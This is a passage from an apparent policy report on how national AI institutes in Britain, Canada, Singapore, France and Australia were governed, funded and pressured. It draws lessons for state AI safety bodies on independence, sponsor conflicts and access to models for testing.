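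A state AI safety body could make the same mistake if it hired mainly from the fields that seemed most important when it opened. It needs some staff whose job is to follow what developers are planning and to tell their managers when the current tests are out of date.

### Why critics make an exception for the defence programme

The Turing's defence and security programme dates from 2017. Its partners are GCHQ, the domestic security agency MI5, and the Ministry of Defence and its research laboratory. It has also attracted work from the US Department of Defense and from DSO, Singapore's defence research organisation. One of its groups, the AI for Cyber Defence research centre, studies software agents that learn by trial and error to protect a computer network or find its weaknesses.

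The best-known part is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which does policy research for security officials. Its reports have covered how intelligence analysts can work with machines, unpredictable AI systems, and the use of publicly available information as intelligence. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for ministers, commissioned a report on the use of AI in national security decisions. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that in April 2026 CETaS urged the government to prepare for several routes to more advanced AI, including hybrid systems and specialised models, because it doubted that larger models alone would bring the next breakthroughs. CETaS may be wrong, but this is the sort of advice the Blair Institute thought the government had lacked before ChatGPT.

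Chalmers credits the defence programme's independence within the Turing, its use of staff from outside universities and its direct dealings with the security agencies, but it is difficult to say which mattered most. Project Bluebird and IceNet were not part of the ringfenced programme, but they had clear users in Britain's air traffic control company and the British Antarctic Survey, and the five-year review praised both projects. The research engineers succeeded as a separate team without a single patron. Clear users and a separate team therefore each seem to help on their own, and the defence programme had both. The users may have mattered more for choosing worthwhile problems, and the separate team for finishing the work when the users needed it.

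There is also less evidence about the programme's quality than about that of the Turing's open research. Anyone can read the CETaS reports, but much of the other work is secret. Intelligence agencies seldom criticise their suppliers in public, so the strongest sign that they were satisfied is that they continued to fund the programme.

State AI safety bodies have clear users too, because ministers and security agencies need to know what a new model can do. But a defence customer generally wants a tool that works, while a minister who has courted a developer may hope for a favourable result. Having a clear user keeps an evaluator's work relevant but doesn't protect the evaluator from pressure to report such a result.

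### Cuts, complaints and a minister's letter

The Turing began to narrow its work before any minister publicly told it to. In 2024 more than 90 staff, about a fifth of the workforce, complained to the board about a cost-cutting programme that included redundancies, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* quotes an April 2025 news report on what was probably the same protest, a December 2024 letter in which scores of staff said they had lost confidence in the leadership. According to that report, the Turing planned to close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects, was considering job cuts, and would give priority to defence, the environment and health.

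This did not satisfy Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who wrote to the Turing in July 2025 that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of its activities, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). He also suggested overhauling the leadership team. Further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Minister Tells Turing AI Institute To Focus On Defense*.

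Kyle had little formal authority to make these demands. Chalmers points out that ministers did not choose the Turing's chief executive or chair and had no part in setting its strategy. A 2017 law bars ministers from interfering in UKRI's funding decisions once they have approved its overall strategy, and the strategy then in force ran until 2027. Writing on 14 August 2025, Chalmers expected the Turing to ignore the letter, because its chief executive and chair had told staff they had no plans to change its focus.

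The next day the two of them agreed in public to "step up" defence work. They would continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions or other funders' interests, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty* reported that a "significant" number of projects would close, finish or become separate ventures. The Turing gave way within seven weeks to a minister who had no power to direct it. Its legal independence mattered much less than its need for public money, and the same would probably be true of an arm's-length AI safety body with one government funder.

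Staff meanwhile complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the Turing's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver its mission, and described a "toxic internal culture". UKRI had received an earlier, anonymous complaint. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports that UKRI said it had passed this complaint to the institute, and that the Turing said an independent investigation of it had found no concerns. Employees who fear their managers are unlikely to confide in a funder that passes complaints to their employer, even if the investigation that follows is fair.

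Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that by 5 September the commission had opened a compliance case, in which it checks whether trustees are meeting their duties. In March 2026 the commission gave the charity advice, which is one of its milder responses but does not clear the trustees of everything staff had alleged.

Jean Innes announced her resignation as chief executive on 4 September 2025, saying that the new strategy and restructuring were nearly complete and that it was the "right time for new leadership" (Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025)). Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in a reshuffle the same month. In Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), one member of staff said that Innes's departure alone would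 not fix the Turing, because other leaders had been there for years before her.

That article also describes a confusing staff meeting after the resignation. Leaders reportedly said that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, but later said that the Turing had to concentrate on the government's priorities. They reportedly said that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy, the area that included much of the ethics work.

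In October the Turing announced a new programme that still covered all three grand challenges. The institute promised faster forecasts of weather, oceans and sea ice, and work to cut emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). It also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former head of the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise the board on defence. After a year of cuts and protests, the Turing had the same main subjects as in 2023, but it put more weight on defence and had fewer projects in each subject.

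### The funder's verdicts in 2026

UKRI published a midterm review of the Turing over the Easter weekend of 2026. In *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, UKRI calls the review independent, although UKRI conducted it and its research council helped found the Turing. The reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence, as the five-year review had, but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory".

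They recommended a "clear, single purpose mission" with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and more open ways of setting priorities. They wanted the Turing to bring back outside scientific advice, about four years after its trustees had stood down the scientific advisory board. They also recommended giving important stakeholders a place on the board. This could make the Turing more useful to the departments and agencies that rely on it, but if the new members could block decisions, it could also recreate the 2015 arrangement with different owners.

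The reviewers also asked the Turing and the research council to agree a framework for judging value for money, which they still lacked two years after the award of £100 million. In September 2025 Lord Vallance, a science minister, had been asked in the House of Lords about delivery plans, annual reviews and performance indicators for the grant. His answer, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), supplied none of these. He said that the Turing had made progress but needed to move further away from "a broad portfolio of projects". Without an agreed measure, neither the government nor the Turing could show whether the institute had delivered.

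The leadership changed at about the same time. Doug Gurr, who had chaired the board since before the 2023 strategy, left to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and the Turing named George Williamson as chief executive from May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. UKRI said it would work with Williamson on a plan due by September and then have the plan independently assessed.

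On 30 November reviewers reported "positive progress" on value for money and thought the Turing was on the right track, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Few research projects started after Easter could have produced results by then, so the improvement is probably in the Turing's plans and management. It will take longer to learn whether the research has become more useful.

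### Whether ministers corrected the drift or added to it

The government argued that the Turing had spread itself too thinly and was spending public money. A spokesperson for Kyle's department told Times Higher Education that the institute was independent, but relied so heavily on public funding that the government should have "some kind of input" on its future. The Turing's history supports the claim that it was spread too thinly. It had taken on new purposes for a decade, and even its strategy for concentrating its work left room for most of them. The midterm review reached a similar conclusion to Kyle's, but this is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers were working after he had made his wishes public.

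Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, called a near-exclusive focus on defence "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was". He wanted the institute to advise the government on matters such as ethical regulation. But its original mission was data science, with very broad aims, and it was working on defence six years before it named any grand challenges, so supporters and critics of the defence focus could both cite its history.

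Clement-Jones made a better point when he said that the shift to defence could serve as "cover for broader institutional failure". The five-year review had found weaknesses in how the institute was governed, planned its finances and set priorities. Focusing on defence would not fix any of these.

Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, worried that a narrow focus would exclude many academics and that people might then stop seeing the Turing as the national institute (Times Higher Education). This is a real loss, particularly for researchers who cannot or will not do military work. It is also hard to avoid, because any mission excludes somebody, and the Turing had got into difficulty partly by trying to include everyone. Crowcroft would accept less narrowing than the government wanted. He asks why the Turing should have only a few challenges when finance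 and other industries want its help, and complains of "noisy side channels from government" that undermined the independence of its research.

On balance, ministers pushed the Turing towards a choice it should have made itself, but they did it in a damaging way. In 2024, when the Turing's strategy gave health, the environment and defence equal standing, the government promised it five years of funding. About a year later, Kyle made further investment depend on a different order of priorities. Researchers who had joined to work on health inequality or online safety had good reason to feel misled. Chalmers warned that the feud might also drive away the defence specialists the government most wanted to keep.

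Kyle, Innes and Gurr had all left their posts by the middle of 2026, and in July the government broke up the department that had sent the letter. Coleman and Lawrence report in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Vallance now chairs a new AI Taskforce. The defence focus remained after these departures because UKRI had adopted it in the midterm review. A minister could redirect a state AI safety body in a similar way, for example by telling it to stop testing for one kind of harm, and the body might then have no settled remit to cite in response. A published remit with fixed review dates would force the minister to explain the change, though it would not prevent it.

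### Proposals to close or rebuild the institute

In June 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed that the government close the Turing and fund a national laboratory called Sentinel in its place. They wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI. Sentinel would "test, understand and control safe AI" and work with private companies. A technical expert would lead it, and it would have the same freedom to recruit as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder with unusual independence. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a passage in which they ask for a wider remit than the Turing's, much more money and better governance.

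Adrian Smith, then the Turing's chief executive, dismissed the comments as "ill-informed" and said the critics had not consulted widely. He argued that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI, that the Turing was "uniquely placed" to be one, and that ministers should invest more (Times Higher Education). His quoted reply does not address language models, which were the main reason for doubting that the Turing could do the job.

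Blair and Hague diagnosed the problem better than they designed the replacement, Sentinel. They wanted it to do frontier research in the manner of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to become the "brain" of an international AI regulator within five years, and to collaborate with the companies whose models it was meant to control. With all these duties, Sentinel would have had the Turing's problem of too many purposes from its first day, and a greater risk of capture. They were more convincing when they argued that it is better not to fund something at all than to fund it too little to matter internationally. By that standard, £20 million a year may be plenty for forecasting sea ice, but it is far too little for building frontier models.

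In July 2025, shortly after Kyle's letter, a think tank called the Centre for British Progress argued that the government should have the Turing "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up". UKTN reports that it wanted to replace every trustee, with priority for leaders from AI, defence and start-ups, and to appoint a chief executive with defence experience. Its accusation that the Turing ignored defence and national security is plainly an exaggeration, since the Turing had worked for the security agencies for eight years and had made defence one of its three main subjects. The case for replacing the board is stronger, because some trustees had served throughout the institute's troubles. But a board full of start-up leaders would bring commercial interests of its own, a particular problem for an AI safety body that copied the idea.

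Chalmers preferred a well-funded institute for defence technology outside government, though he doubted that ministers would create one. Such an institute would have let the Turing's defence team grow without making the Turing's other researchers adapt to it.

Ministers never closed the Turing, and for advice on frontier AI they turned to their new taskforce instead.

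## Canada's three AI institutes and its AI safety institute

Canada launched the world's first national AI strategy in 2017, according to *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy* by The Dais, a Toronto policy institute. The government funded three separate institutes in cities where leading AI researchers already worked, rather than a single consortium like the Turing. When it set up an AI safety body in 2024, it put an office in the industry ministry and gave more than half the money to a programme for the same research community.

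### Money for three cities

The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy began with $125 million for 2017–22 (this and later Canadian figures are in Canadian dollars). The money went to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that had supported neural network research before it was popular. CIFAR used the money to fund researchers at Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton.

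Mila developed around Yoshua Bengio and Vector around Geoffrey Hinton. Both men pioneered deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from large amounts of data. Amii's best-known researcher is Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Each institute therefore started with someone students and other researchers wanted to work with. The three were also separate organisations, so a university in Montreal could not veto a decision in Toronto.

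The main official assessment is the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry. ISED also leads the strategy, so the evaluators were judging their own employer's programme. Interviewees liked having several smaller organisations, which could specialise and spread projects more evenly around the country. But the arrangement duplicated some work and cost more to oversee. Coordination was mostly informal, and some people were confused about whether CIFAR was in charge of the whole arrangement.

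Most steps in a project to buy more computing power for AI researchers ran one to two years late, partly because so many organisations had to agree on the purchases and on how to share the machines. The institutes wanted quick access, while the ministry and the national computing body added steps to make the process fair. A delay like that is annoying for a research institute, but an evaluator with a few weeks to test a model could not work around it.

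The second phase of the strategy provided $443.8 million for 2021–31. CIFAR received $208 million of this over ten years for research posts, training and collaboration. The three institutes also received $60 million over five years directly from the ministry to help companies use AI and turn research into products. Most of the rest went to industry-led "innovation clusters", computing and technical standards.

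The institutes took on more duties as their funding grew. They were soon training about 40,000 people a year, and Amii was writing AI lessons for schools and preparing courses for energy workers. In June 2026 a new national strategy promised $2.3 billion in all, including about 70 more research posts, Swensrude (2026) reported in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*. Another $130 million would go to commercialisation programmes at the institutes, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. The Turing had also taken on more purposes, but Canada's research posts had their own ten-year budget at CIFAR, which probably protected them when ministers became more interested in commercial results.

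### Research chairs as a way to keep talent

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme is the strategy's main tool for keeping researchers in the country. Each chair goes to an individual researcher, who normally remains a university professor and joins one of the three institutes. The funding lasts five years, and holders can use it to recruit students and researchers or to change the direction of their work. It makes the academic job more attractive by giving holders a research team and close colleagues and by reducing the time they spend applying for grants, but it does not raise their pay to the level that AI developers offer.

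Canadian institutions have also let leading researchers work for companies. Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade from 2013. Joelle Pineau led AI research at Meta while she was a professor at McGill University and a member of Mila. These arrangements probably kept some people in Canada who would otherwise have left academia. They would not suit an evaluator, because nobody should judge a model's safety while being paid by its developer.

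ISED counted 129 chairs in 2023–24, up from 113 two years earlier. In its survey of chair holders, 61% said they had considered a similar position at an institution abroad, and 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. A 2022 evaluation of CIFAR also found that the first phase attracted and retained researchers.

This is reasonable evidence that the chairs helped, but the survey reached only people who had accepted one, so it cannot show how many turned the offer down or later left. The question about positions at other institutions is also better evidence about competition from other universities than from Google or OpenAI. Chair holders also have an obvious interest in the programme, and 84% of them called the strategy "extremely important".

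An outside measure is less favourable. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, ranked Canada second in the world in 2019, with 10% of the top 0.5% of AI researchers. By 2022 Canada had fallen to sixth, with 3%. ISED's evaluators explained that Canada's numbers had grown but other countries' had grown faster. That may be right, but such a large drop in three years could also partly reflect departures, and percentages for such a small group are volatile.

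The chairs may have done more to train the next generation. Their holders supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, almost twice the target of 160. How much Canada benefited depends on where those graduates went to work, which the count doesn't measure.

### Why the companies grew elsewhere

Retaining professors did not mean that Canadian companies used their research. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in 2026, reports that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. It concedes that "too much Canadian innovation is captured and scaled elsewhere". Forster (2026), in *Canada's place at the AI frontier*, similarly argues that Canadian research shaped the AI industry but the biggest AI developers grew abroad. The main exception is Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models.

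The 2025 evaluation gives some of the reasons. Venture capital is scarcer in Canada than in the United States, and investors are more cautious. In 2022–23, 62% of venture investment was foreign. Many firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad, and American companies make most of the acquisitions. Chair holders filed 68% of their intellectual property in other countries, though this is not in itself a loss, since inventors normally file wherever they expect customers.

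The institutes reported better results than evaluators found when they surveyed the companies the institutes had helped. In 2024–25, Amii reported that all its industry partners had new or improved products, services or processes, while Mila reported 67% and Vector 79%. In the survey, 53% of companies had developed at least one new AI product or tool after working with an institute, and only 12% reported higher revenue. The questions differ, and revenue takes time to appear. Still, a state AI safety body that reports on its own usefulness should expect readers to discount its results too.

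The chairs were meant to keep researchers in Canada, and a professor's award cannot give a start-up investors or customers, so it would be unfair to judge the chairs by Canada's lack of a company like Google. That lack still matters for Canada's safety body, because most of the companies it would want to test have their headquarters, computers and most important regulators in another country.

### Company sponsors at Vector and Mila

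The ministry expects the institutes to raise half of their revenue from outside the federal government. Vector raised 52%, Mila 53% and Amii 47%, according to the 2025 evaluation. This money includes provincial grants as well as companies' contributions and fees, so industry's share of each institute's revenue is smaller than these percentages.

Some of the companies are AI developers. Google promised money to Bengio's group in Montreal in 2016 and was one of Vector's founding sponsors in 2017. Vector has also passed on Google cloud computing credits to businesses in its programmes. In ISED's survey, 56% of respondents said the credits had significantly improved their ability to bring AI products to market.

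Google gains contact with researchers and possible customers, and small companies get computing power they might not be able to afford. Like DeepMind's donation to the Turing, this support becomes a problem only if the institute also evaluates AI models, as Vector has done. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists a Vector study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models among the safety programme's projects. A list of leading models would normally include at least one of Google's.

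There is no evidence that sponsorship affected that study. Sponsors are also fairly unlikely to sway a public comparison of models already on sale, because other researchers can repeat it. The risk would be greater in a confidential test of an unreleased model, where a few people decide how serious a finding is and outsiders cannot check. Those people might know that a harsh verdict could lose their colleagues a sponsor, even if nobody at the company had mentioned it. Publishing a list of sponsors would not remove that pressure. An institute that wanted to run such tests would need a separate testing unit that takes no money from developers, and probably no computing credits.

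Funding from banks or retailers is less of a problem because they buy AI systems and have reason to want honest tests. But a bank that has built its services on one developer's model may not welcome a report that the model is unsafe.

### How the Canadian AI Safety Institute divides the work

The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. According to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, the institute has an office inside ISED that handles policy and international relations, and two research streams. CIFAR runs one stream, in which researchers propose their own projects. The government chooses the projects in the other and carries them out with the National Research Council, its own research organisation.

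CIFAR's stream receives $27 million. The money funds research projects and helps the three institutes hire staff scientists to work on safety, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. That leaves $23 million over five years for the office, the National Research Council's projects and everything else. ISED's web page for the institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, does not list a director or the number of staff.

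The three institutes have a large say in CIFAR's programme. They are represented on the council that guides it, alongside CIFAR, the National Research Council and other experts, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). Catherine Régis of Mila and Nicolas Papernot of Vector co-direct the programme. Bengio led the international scientific report that the programme used as its first guide to priorities, and leads one of the first projects it funded.

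In a field this small, it would be hard to find qualified advisers who had no interest in the grants. The arrangement still resembles the Turing's, where the universities that shared control also received the money. CIFAR sits between the government and the institutes, which helps because it can ask outside reviewers to choose the projects. The overlap would be more serious if the programme started to judge particular companies' models, because the institutes have sponsors to protect as well as grants.

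CIFAR made its first ten awards in June 2025, each worth $100,000, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). They covered misinformation, generative AI and the safety of autonomous systems. Bengio's project looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Two larger research networks followed in November, one on fake evidence in the courts and the other on AI models that handle minority dialects badly. Each network can receive up to $700,000 over two or three years, according to The Logic. Together, the 12 awards make up the $2.4 million CIFAR reports for 2025.

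In February 2026 CIFAR committed another $1 million to four Canadian projects in an international research fund led by AISI. Each project receives up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The fund supports alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Two of the four grants went to holders of CIFAR chairs at Amii (Amii, 2026).

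These subjects reflect a deliberate choice. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would start with known and emerging risks, not the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. Courts need help with fake evidence, but research on deepfakes and dialects gives a government little idea of whether the next model could help someone attack a power grid.

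The government's own stream had started 13 projects by late 2025, including work on deepfake detection, autonomous AI agents and new model evaluations. The institute also took part in joint tests, led by Singapore and the UK, of how models behave in different languages, and contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. It co-leads the international network's research on AI-generated content with Australia. In July 2026 it published its first blog post, on what information evaluators should share about their tests.

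### Testing frontier models and the dispute over OpenAI's files

The joint language tests are real evaluations, but they do not test models for dangerous abilities before deployment, and neither the minister's briefing nor the institute's web page mentions a test that does. The institute has signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on safety research and testing. Cohere is a sensible first partner because it is Canadian, but the most capable models come from other companies.

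The institute's most public task so far followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT because of worrying interactions but had not alerted the police. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met OpenAI's chief executive in March. The company promised a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, and Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

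On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Less than three weeks later he said the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI". Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* adds that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms.

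The institute had to negotiate for access to a company's procedures even after a disaster and with a minister's public support. Voluntary access works this way when a developer has reason to be careful. Solomon's early announcement can't have helped, because an evaluator loses authority when its minister claims access it does not yet have. With statutory powers, the institute could have demanded the documents and argued about confidentiality afterwards.

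The national strategy of June 2026 promised $50 million to expand the institute, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy does not specify whether this is in addition to the original $50 million. In October Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says it combines Canadian research with British expertise in testing. The two governments will share information on frontier models but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

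Relying on AISI for testing may make sense for a country of Canada's size. It avoids duplicating expensive work, and developers may prefer to deal with fewer evaluators. But Canada would depend on access that developers grant to another government, whose agreements may not let it share everything it learns. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the most capable models are often used internally by companies and have not been released. Bello wants Canada and the EU to demand visibility into these models together, which would give them more influence than either has alone.

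### What research grants can do for evaluation

Grants are a good way to develop new testing methods. A government office is unlikely to think of every promising way to find out whether a model is hiding its reasons or behaving differently because it detects a test. A programme that funds a dozen university teams to try different ideas can still succeed if several of them fail. Chair holders told ISED's evaluators that stable, flexible funding had let them move quickly into new subjects, such as AI safety. Grants also pay to train people whom a government testing office can later hire.

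Researchers who choose their own questions are also partly protected from politics. By 2025 many governments were more interested in getting businesses to use AI than in its dangers. A minister with the same priorities could redirect the office in ISED within weeks, but a professor with a two-year grant could continue researching those dangers and publish the results.

A grant programme is much worse at running tests when they are needed. CIFAR took about seven months from the launch to announce its first awards, and a year to announce the networks. AISI found that downloadable models also took seven months to match closed ones in cyber ability. An evaluator has to run the same tests on each new model and record the results in the same way. Even with faster funding, academics would have good reason to move on after the first round, because they get little credit for repeating an experiment.

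Access to models is another obstacle. A developer might lend an unreleased model to one government team with secure computers and staff bound by secrecy, but it is unlikely to trust a dozen university groups with it, especially when their students may be applying for jobs at rival companies. Grant-holders also have no standing duty to warn ministers. Even if they do, someone in government has to understand the warning well enough to act on it, and the smaller the office in ISED, the more that depends on a few people.

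The National Research Council projects are closer to what evaluation needs, because the government sets the questions and can use permanent staff to answer them. If the new $50 million is meant for model evaluations, most of it should go to those projects or to testers in the office. CIFAR's programme could then focus on inventing tests for the evaluators to use.

### Singapore's university centre and France's network

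Singapore also relies on university researchers, but it has put them in a permanent centre. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University was set up in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million, according to CFG. Its safety work covers testing, safer model design and ways to trace AI-generated content to its source. A permanent centre can keep the same people and tools from one test to the next, which may help explain why Singapore red-teamed a frontier model early and led the language tests that Canada joined. The centre still has to attract testers to a university, where careers usually depend on publications. In 2024, CFG could not establish how much of the grant was left.

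France relies more on professional testers. In 2024, before the government announced its INESIA network, two future members, Inria and the national measurement and testing laboratory, were setting up an AI evaluation centre. CFG reports that they planned to develop new tests, provide the equipment to run them and hold a regular evaluation campaign. Staff at a measurement laboratory are used to repeating a procedure exactly, the part of evaluation work that suits Canada's grant-holders least. But INESIA is not a legal entity, so it cannot itself employ testers or sign an access agreement with a developer. One of its members has to do so, and the others have to agree on what that member may share, which could cause delays like those in Canada's computing project.

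## Australia's NICTA and Data61 and the pressure to earn outside income

Canada kept its AI institutes separate and increased their funding over time. Australia built one national centre for computing research, decided after 12 years to stop funding it, and merged it into the national science agency. In 2021 that agency disbanded one of the centre's most admired research teams, partly because it saw little prospect of building an industry on the team's work.

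### From NICTA to Data61

John Howard's government created National ICT Australia (NICTA) in 2002, according to the Australian business publication SmartCompany. NICTA did research in information and communications technology. According to the government directory's entry for *National ICT Australia Limited*, its federal money came through the communications department, and it also received support from three states, the Australian Capital Territory and at least eight universities. Several companies grew out of its research, including the audio technology firm Audinate.

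In 2014 Tony Abbott's government decided to end NICTA's federal funding from July 2016. It also cut the budget of the national science agency, CSIRO, by A$115 million over four years, according to Information Age's *CSIRO NICTA merger goes ahead*. NICTA was reluctant to join CSIRO, and its chief executive, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, led a search for other money until he resigned unexpectedly in late 2014. The search failed. Having a dozen state and university partners did not protect NICTA from the loss of one federal funder.

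In August 2015 ministers announced that NICTA would merge with CSIRO's Digital Productivity unit to form Data61. Macfarlane and Turnbull (2015), in *CSIRO NICTA join forces*, promised a "digital research powerhouse" that would benefit Australian industry, and praised both organisations for taking technology to market. The first head, Adrian Turner, was an entrepreneur with 18 years in Silicon Valley. A commentator in InnovationAus' *NICTA now calls CSIRO home* welcomed the merger but worried that Turner was "all about the business". The commentator thought building research capability, including training some 300 doctoral students, had to come first.

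NICTA and the CSIRO unit each had about 350 staff before the merger. CSIRO had signalled that up to 200 NICTA staff could lose their jobs, according to iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over*. Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that many of the losses would be among support staff. A spokesperson added that the priority was to maintain research capability, according to CIO's *Merged CSIRO and NICTA to become ‘Data61’*. This was a reasonable defence, since merged organisations rarely need duplicate support staff.

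By October 2015 Data61 had 589 staff, roughly 110 fewer than its two parent organisations had employed. The figure comes from CSIRO's evidence to senators in the Economics Legislation Committee's *Data61 Organisation chart* (2015). It doesn't separate researchers from support staff, so it doesn't show whether CSIRO protected its research. In late 2015 the federal government then put new money into the merger as part of an innovation package, which eased fears of hundreds of job losses, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *Data61 transfer complete* (2016).

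Universities also lent 124 people to Data61, but together they did the work of about 32 full-time staff, or little more than a day a week each. The Turing had similar part-timers and relied on them to lead its programmes. Data61 had its own workforce, all employed on CSIRO's terms by August 2016, so loyalty to a university was a smaller problem there than money.

### How an income target changes a laboratory

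Governments often want a research institute to earn part of its budget from clients, and Canada sets its three AI institutes a similar target for outside revenue. Such a target forces researchers to find out whether anyone wants their work and makes it harder for a laboratory to stay in a dead field out of habit. Meeting the target can also take up a far larger share of staff time than the share of the budget it brings in.

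Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers, each costing A$200,000 a year, and the government pays A$14 million of the A$20 million total. The laboratory has to earn the other A$6 million, or 30% of its budget. If clients pay the full cost of the work, 30 researchers can earn it. But clients of public laboratories often expect a discount. If they pay only half the cost, the laboratory needs 60 researchers on contracts to earn the same amount, leaving 40 for research that no client has ordered. Core funding then covers the other half of the contracts' cost.

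Pressure to earn outside income hurts long projects most. A project that needs eight years to produce a usable result has no client for the first seven, while a contract has a deadline and brings in money. A manager who is short of income will move people to the contract. The long project can lose a person or two each year until it is too small to finish, without anyone deciding to end it.

The best-known researchers tend to do the most contract work, because clients ask for them by name. They also get the most offers from other employers. If they tire of contract work or start to doubt that the laboratory will survive, they can leave at once, and some of their clients may follow them. The remaining staff must then meet the same income target with fewer researchers whom clients want. State AI safety bodies would be especially vulnerable to such departures, because AI developers are keen to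 hire their best testers.

### Why CSIRO dropped the seL4 team

NICTA's most famous product was seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use the computer's memory and devices, so an attacker who takes it over usually controls the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does as little as possible itself and keeps the other parts of the system apart, so that a fault in one need not spread to the rest.

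The small size also made it practical to verify seL4 formally, which means writing down exactly what the program should do and then proving mathematically that the code does it. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case, provided that its assumptions hold (for example, that the processor works as its makers describe). According to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, seL4 was the first operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of its security, and defence and aerospace organisations have used it.

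Trustworthy Systems, the team behind seL4, had already tried to make a business of its work. In 2006 it spun out Open Kernel Labs, which the American defence contractor General Dynamics bought in 2012. The company's Australian office later closed. Marshall said the team's software went into two billion mobile devices, but the deal brought no continuing royalties, according to InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*. In 2014 seL4 became open source, so anyone could use it without paying. About six years later its developers launched a foundation to coordinate the work and raise money, and Data61 promised in *seL4 developers launch open source foundation* that the team would "continue to drive the kernel's evolution".

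In May 2021, about a year after that promise, managers told staff that Trustworthy Systems no longer fitted the agency's strategy and that they would dissolve it. The team had shrunk over the previous year, according to InnovationAus. The closure was part of a restructuring that put up to 70 jobs at risk in three research areas. CSIRO planned to create new AI-related posts, but expected staff numbers to take two years to recover.

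Marshall gave two reasons. He did not think it feasible to build a company on seL4 in Australia, and the work did not fit CSIRO's new focus on AI. He said the technology was "very mature" and open source, so it was hard to see how an industry could grow from it (InnovationAus). A spokesperson told iTnews that the field was "now well supported outside the organisation".

Gernot Heiser, the team's founder and a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), objected on his blog, microkerneldude. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021) he called the team a "shining example of research excellence" with a rare record of getting its solutions used in the real world. In another post, *There's more to it, Dr Marshall* (2021), he pointed out that Data61 still had company contracts that only this team could fulfil. Data61 had assured those partners that it would deliver, while it was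 making the people who did the work redundant.

iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reports that UNSW stepped in within two weeks with six months of funding. The team had more than a dozen people at CSIRO and about as many at the university. Most could now stay together, but several core members might still leave because of the redundancies (InnovationAus). In July the group announced its return to UNSW. Heiser wrote in *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021) that by November he was working 60-hour weeks "to undo the damage caused by CSIRO" and thought he was winning.

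### Whether commercial pressure was to blame

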